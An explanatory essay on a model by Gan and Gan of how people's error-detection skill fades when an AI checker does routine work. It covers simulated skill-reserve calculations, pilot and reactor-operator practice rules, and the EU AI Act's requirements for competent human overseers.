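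The model assumes that people and the checker supply independent evidence. The squares of their d′ scores then add up, so two equally good checks are better than one but not twice as good. Suppose a clinic's doctors and its AI each wrongly flag 5% of healthy patients, and the clinic combines their evidence as well as possible. If the AI alone would find 90% of cancers and the doctors alone would find 80%, together they would find 98.6%. If the doctors' skill faded until they could find only 70% alone, together they would still find 97.7%. The clinic would hardly notice the decline until the AI went down and the doctors found 70 cancers in every hundred instead of 80. In practice, people and AI often miss the same cases, so the combined figures would probably be lower.

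### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

In the main example, people lose 15% of their skill each period unless they renew it. They can practise by doing some of the routine work by hand, which reduces their output, or take separate training, which also costs money. The checker is unavailable a fifth of the time. Each organisation chooses the mix of practice and training that minimises its total long-run costs, including the harm from missed errors.

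The table compares three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each has just gone a long time without a failure and operates at a 5% false-alarm rate. Skill is in units of d′ squared.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill kept | Errors detected while the checker works | When it first fails | 1 period later | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
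| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middling | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | None | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker misses almost no errors while the checker works. When the checker fails, the organisation's people detect 21.5% of errors, not much better than the 12.6% that people with no special training would catch. They start rebuilding their skill at once, and within ten periods the gap between the best-equipped and worst-equipped organisations shrinks from more than 53 percentage points to about six.

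These figures are simulated. Gan and Gan chose the settings for illustration and did not estimate them from a real workplace, so the fall to 21.5% is not a forecast for a real hospital. A period could be a week or a year, and the recovery is much less reassuring if it is a year. In the simulation, new training also takes effect in the next period. A profession that needs years to train someone would recover much more slowly.

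The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every missed error, but they still let the skill decline because it adds so little while the checker works. By the model's formula, 5.12 units of skill raise detection from 47% to 87% alongside the weakest checker, but only from 99.1% to 99.9% alongside the best one. The skill would be very useful if the checker failed, but a working checker has only a 3% chance of being down in the next period. So the managers save the cost of practice and accept a bad start to an occasional failure. They still keep a little training because the first few units are cheap.

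Bainbridge thought the most successful automatic systems might need the most spending on training, but in this model their owners have the least reason to pay for it.

The result depends on people adding something even when the checker is working. If their skill mattered only when the checker failed, improving the checker wouldn't by itself make that skill less valuable. Some tools make expertise more valuable because only an expert can interpret their output. Even within the model, skill and a better checker can increase each other's value when the organisation tolerates very few false alarms (below about 2.3%) and detects fewer than half of its errors. An organisation could find out which case it is in by testing whether its most skilled people gain more from the checker than others.

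The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed. Gan and Gan suggest revealing silent failures by regularly testing the checker on new cases with known answers.

### Fewer errors overall, or a minimum during failures

Over a long simulated history that includes checker failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, and the one with the weakest checker misses 15.0%. During failures, the first organisation misses 41.3% and the second misses 23.0%. Of every 88 errors the first organisation misses, about 83 slip through while its checker is down.

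The outcome view favours the best checker, because 62 fewer missed errors in every thousand is a large improvement. That is hard to argue with if errors are equally harmful and equally common at all times. But sometimes the same event causes errors and disables the checker. For example, a software update might introduce bugs that the checker can't analyse. If errors cluster like this, an organisation that planned for an even spread will have kept too little skill.

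Alternatively, the organisation could set a minimum, such as always having enough skill to detect half of all errors without the checker. Gan and Gan calculate what that would cost, starting all three organisations with the same amount of skill:

| Checker | Lowest total cost per period | Extra cost of the 50% minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest | 1.835 | 0 |
| Middling | 1.203 | 0 |
| Best | 0.701 | 0.106 |

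The minimum adds no cost with the two poorer checkers, because those organisations would keep enough skill anyway. With the best checker it raises the total cost by about 15%, to 0.807, which is still a third less than with the middling checker. In this example, an organisation can therefore meet the minimum and still be much better off with the best checker, so the two sides need not quarrel about whether to use the AI.

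They can still disagree about the 15%. The calculation already counts the harm from errors during failures, so if it is right, the drawbacks of a minimum outweigh its benefits. The best argument for keeping the minimum is that the calculation may be wrong. An organisation that has never had a long failure can only guess how likely one is, and a minimum doesn't depend on that guess. It also limits the damage if errors do cluster.

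The case for a minimum is stronger when someone other than the organisation suffers most of the harm. A woman whose cancer the clinic misses loses far more than the clinic does, unless she sues. In the model, an organisation that has the middling checker and bears only 30% of the harm keeps 0.57 units of skill instead of 2.46, and detects 23% of errors instead of 50% when its checker first fails. An organisation that bears less than about 3% of the harm never pays for any skill. Someone who cares only about results therefore has a reason to want a rule, because the organisation's cheapest choice is no longer the best one for everybody. Making organisations pay for the harm they cause would also help, though even one that paid for all of it might keep less skill than the minimum requires.

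How much skill to keep also depends on the pattern of failures. Two checkers might both be down a fifth of the time, one for scattered single periods and the other for long stretches. If the failures are scattered, having some skill is worth the same whether or not the checker is working today, because today's state doesn't help predict tomorrow's. If they come in long stretches, skill is worth more than twice as much during a failure as before one (4.38 against 1.98 in the model's units), because the failure will probably continue. The clinic therefore can't work out how much skill to keep just from a supplier's promise that its system is available 80% of the time.

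### Training that arrives too late

An organisation might plan to retrain people once the checker fails. Suppose it needs at least 1 unit of skill, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. The organisation would then have to rely on its existing skill for four periods, including the one in which the failure begins.

| | Starting with 1 | Starting with 1.372 |
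| --- | --- | --- |
| When the checker fails | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 period later | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 periods later | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 periods later | 0.729 | 1.000 |

If it starts with exactly the minimum it needs, it falls short after one period. To stay above the minimum throughout, it has to start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372, times that amount. If training needed ten periods to take effect, the starting level would have to be about 2.58 times the minimum.

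The same arithmetic applies to the earlier requirement to detect 90% of errors at 5% false alarms. Squaring 2.93 and subtracting the 0.25 that untrained people contribute leaves about 8.31 units of skill, more than three times what the organisation with the middling checker keeps. With a 10% loss each period and a four-period wait, the organisation would need about 11.4 units at the start, enough to detect around 96% of errors. People who can only just detect 90% of errors when the checker fails will therefore fall below that standard before help arrives.

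An organisation needs less skill in reserve if trainees are already due to qualify, if it can borrow experts, or if checking by hand during the failure keeps people in practice. It also needs less for a short failure. If a clinic loses its network for a day, only the doctors' skill on that day matters. If the AI's supplier went out of business, the clinic would need enough skill to last until it could buy another system or train more readers.

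### Coping with a failure in other ways

Human skill is only one kind of reserve. An organisation that has a good second checker, or can safely delay or suspend its work, may need little or no human skill when the AI fails.

People can also become more cautious during a failure. If they flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the organisation with the best checker detects 50.6% of errors when that checker first fails, up from 21.5%, without any more skill. Detecting 90% of errors also takes about half as much skill at the higher false-alarm rate (4.26 units instead of 8.31). However, people would raise 200 false alarms in every 1,000 sound items instead of 50. That might be acceptable for a few days at a screening clinic with enough doctors and machines for the extra tests, but less so if every false alarm led to surgery.

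Gan and Gan therefore argue that an organisation should keep the skill it needs for the errors that nothing else will catch in time, not that people should do as much of the work as possible.

### What pilots and reactor operators have to do

Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice. In the United States, *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* (eCFR) bars airlines from using a pilot who hasn't made at least three takeoffs and landings in the type of aircraft they will fly within the past 90 days. Takeoffs and landings in an approved simulator count.

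Recent practice seems to matter. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a precise approach by hand. But practice at one task doesn't prepare people for everything. The copilots of Air France 447 needed to fly by hand at high altitude without reliable airspeed readings, which three recent landings wouldn't have taught them to do.

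The rule is stricter for operators of nuclear power reactors, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts at the controls each quarter to keep an active licence, according to the eCFR. At reactors that don't generate power, the minimum is four hours a quarter. Gan and Gan add that an operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning. They also report that every year each operator takes an operating test and practises specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. The test and the emergency practice matter because 56 quiet hours at the controls may teach an operator very little about a reactor that is going wrong.

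The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has preferred advice to quotas for flying by hand. Its *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) reported an increase in errors when pilots flew by hand and warned that continuous use of the autopilot doesn't reinforce their manual flying skills. It encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly manually, but didn't require them to.

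Three years later, government auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines for the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). Only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One told its pilots to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, though its senior managers said the pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. The FAA had recommended more practice without finding out whether pilots were getting it. Its officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide data to confirm this.

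Asking the pilots wouldn't have been a good substitute. The auditors describe a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Using only basic instruments, they averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 out of 5 on different manoeuvres, below the 4 needed to meet the official standard. Formal evaluations could miss such weaknesses because they allowed some automation. One pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can".

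The FAA replied that its new training rule, which airlines had to follow by 2019, would require more manual flying in simulators, including practice at handling stalls and unreliable airspeed. The auditors were not satisfied because the FAA hadn't explained how it knew this would be enough. FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) then advised airlines to train pilots in manual flying, assess them on it, and encourage them to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand when conditions allowed. It advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, "unless based on scientific evidence". FAA's *Survey of Industry’s Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007* (2022) set out a plan to ask airlines what they had done with that advice.

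The FAA had reason to object to quotas. Pilots could meet one by hand-flying ten easy hours in calm weather, or they might hand-fly a busy approach at night because they were behind for the month. But without either a quota or good records, nobody can tell whether pilots practise enough. Judging by the model, the scientific evidence would have to show how well pilots need to perform without automation, how fast that ability fades, and how much of it each hour of practice restores.

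### The European Union's rules for people who oversee AI

In the European Commission's current text, *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The two-person rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where it is disproportionate under the law.

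Article 14 mainly concerns the design of the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using it to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Neither article specifies how much competence is necessary, how people should keep it when the AI does the routine work, or how to test it.

| People who need the skill | Minimum practice | How somebody checks their ability |
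| --- | --- | --- |
| US airline pilots | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | Evaluations, which may allow some automation |
| US power-reactor operators | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter | A yearly operating test |
| Overseers of high-risk AI in the EU | None in Articles 14 and 26 | No test in Articles 14 and 26 |

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but these duties don't apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The clinic's software would probably be in the second group. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design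 changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone but weakened the general duty to teach staff about AI (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Organisations must now support their staff's "AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit Article 14 for some products if other EU safety laws protect people at least as well. That power doesn't cover Article 26, so the duty to choose competent overseers remains.

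Awareness of automation bias is a poor substitute for competence. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's awareness requirement is hard to enforce and falls mostly on the companies that supply AI, although the system's design and the setting where people use it also cause the bias. Gan and Gan cite a review that found neither training nor instructions had prevented the bias. A doctor can know all about automation bias and still be unable to find a tumour that the AI hasn't marked.

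The Act also relies on one of the alternatives to human skill, which is to stop using the system. Article 26 requires an organisation to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or rights. Suspension only slows screening at a clinic with skilled doctors, but it ends screening at a clinic whose doctors can no longer read scans, so managers there will be reluctant to decide that anything is wrong.

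Regulators could define "necessary competence" more precisely by copying the reactor rules. Gan and Gan suggest a minimum amount of checking without AI, a regular test on cases with known answers, and supervised practice for anyone who falls short. They would base the minimum on how many errors people need to detect rather than on a set number of hours.

The right test would depend on the overseer's job. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct individual results as they appear from those who watch for problems across many results over days or weeks. A radiologist who corrects individual results needs to be able to read a scan. Someone who looks for a gradual decline in the AI's accuracy may need statistics more than skill at reading scans.

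Testing people accurately would take many cases. With 100 scans that show cancer and 100 that don't, the typical error in a measurement of d′ is about 0.25. A group of doctors who detect half of all cancers could easily appear to detect 40% or 60%. The test could show that they are far below a 90% standard, but it couldn't detect the skill they lose in a single period. A small clinic would have to combine results from several years, or share a test with other clinics, to find out how fast its doctors were losing skill.
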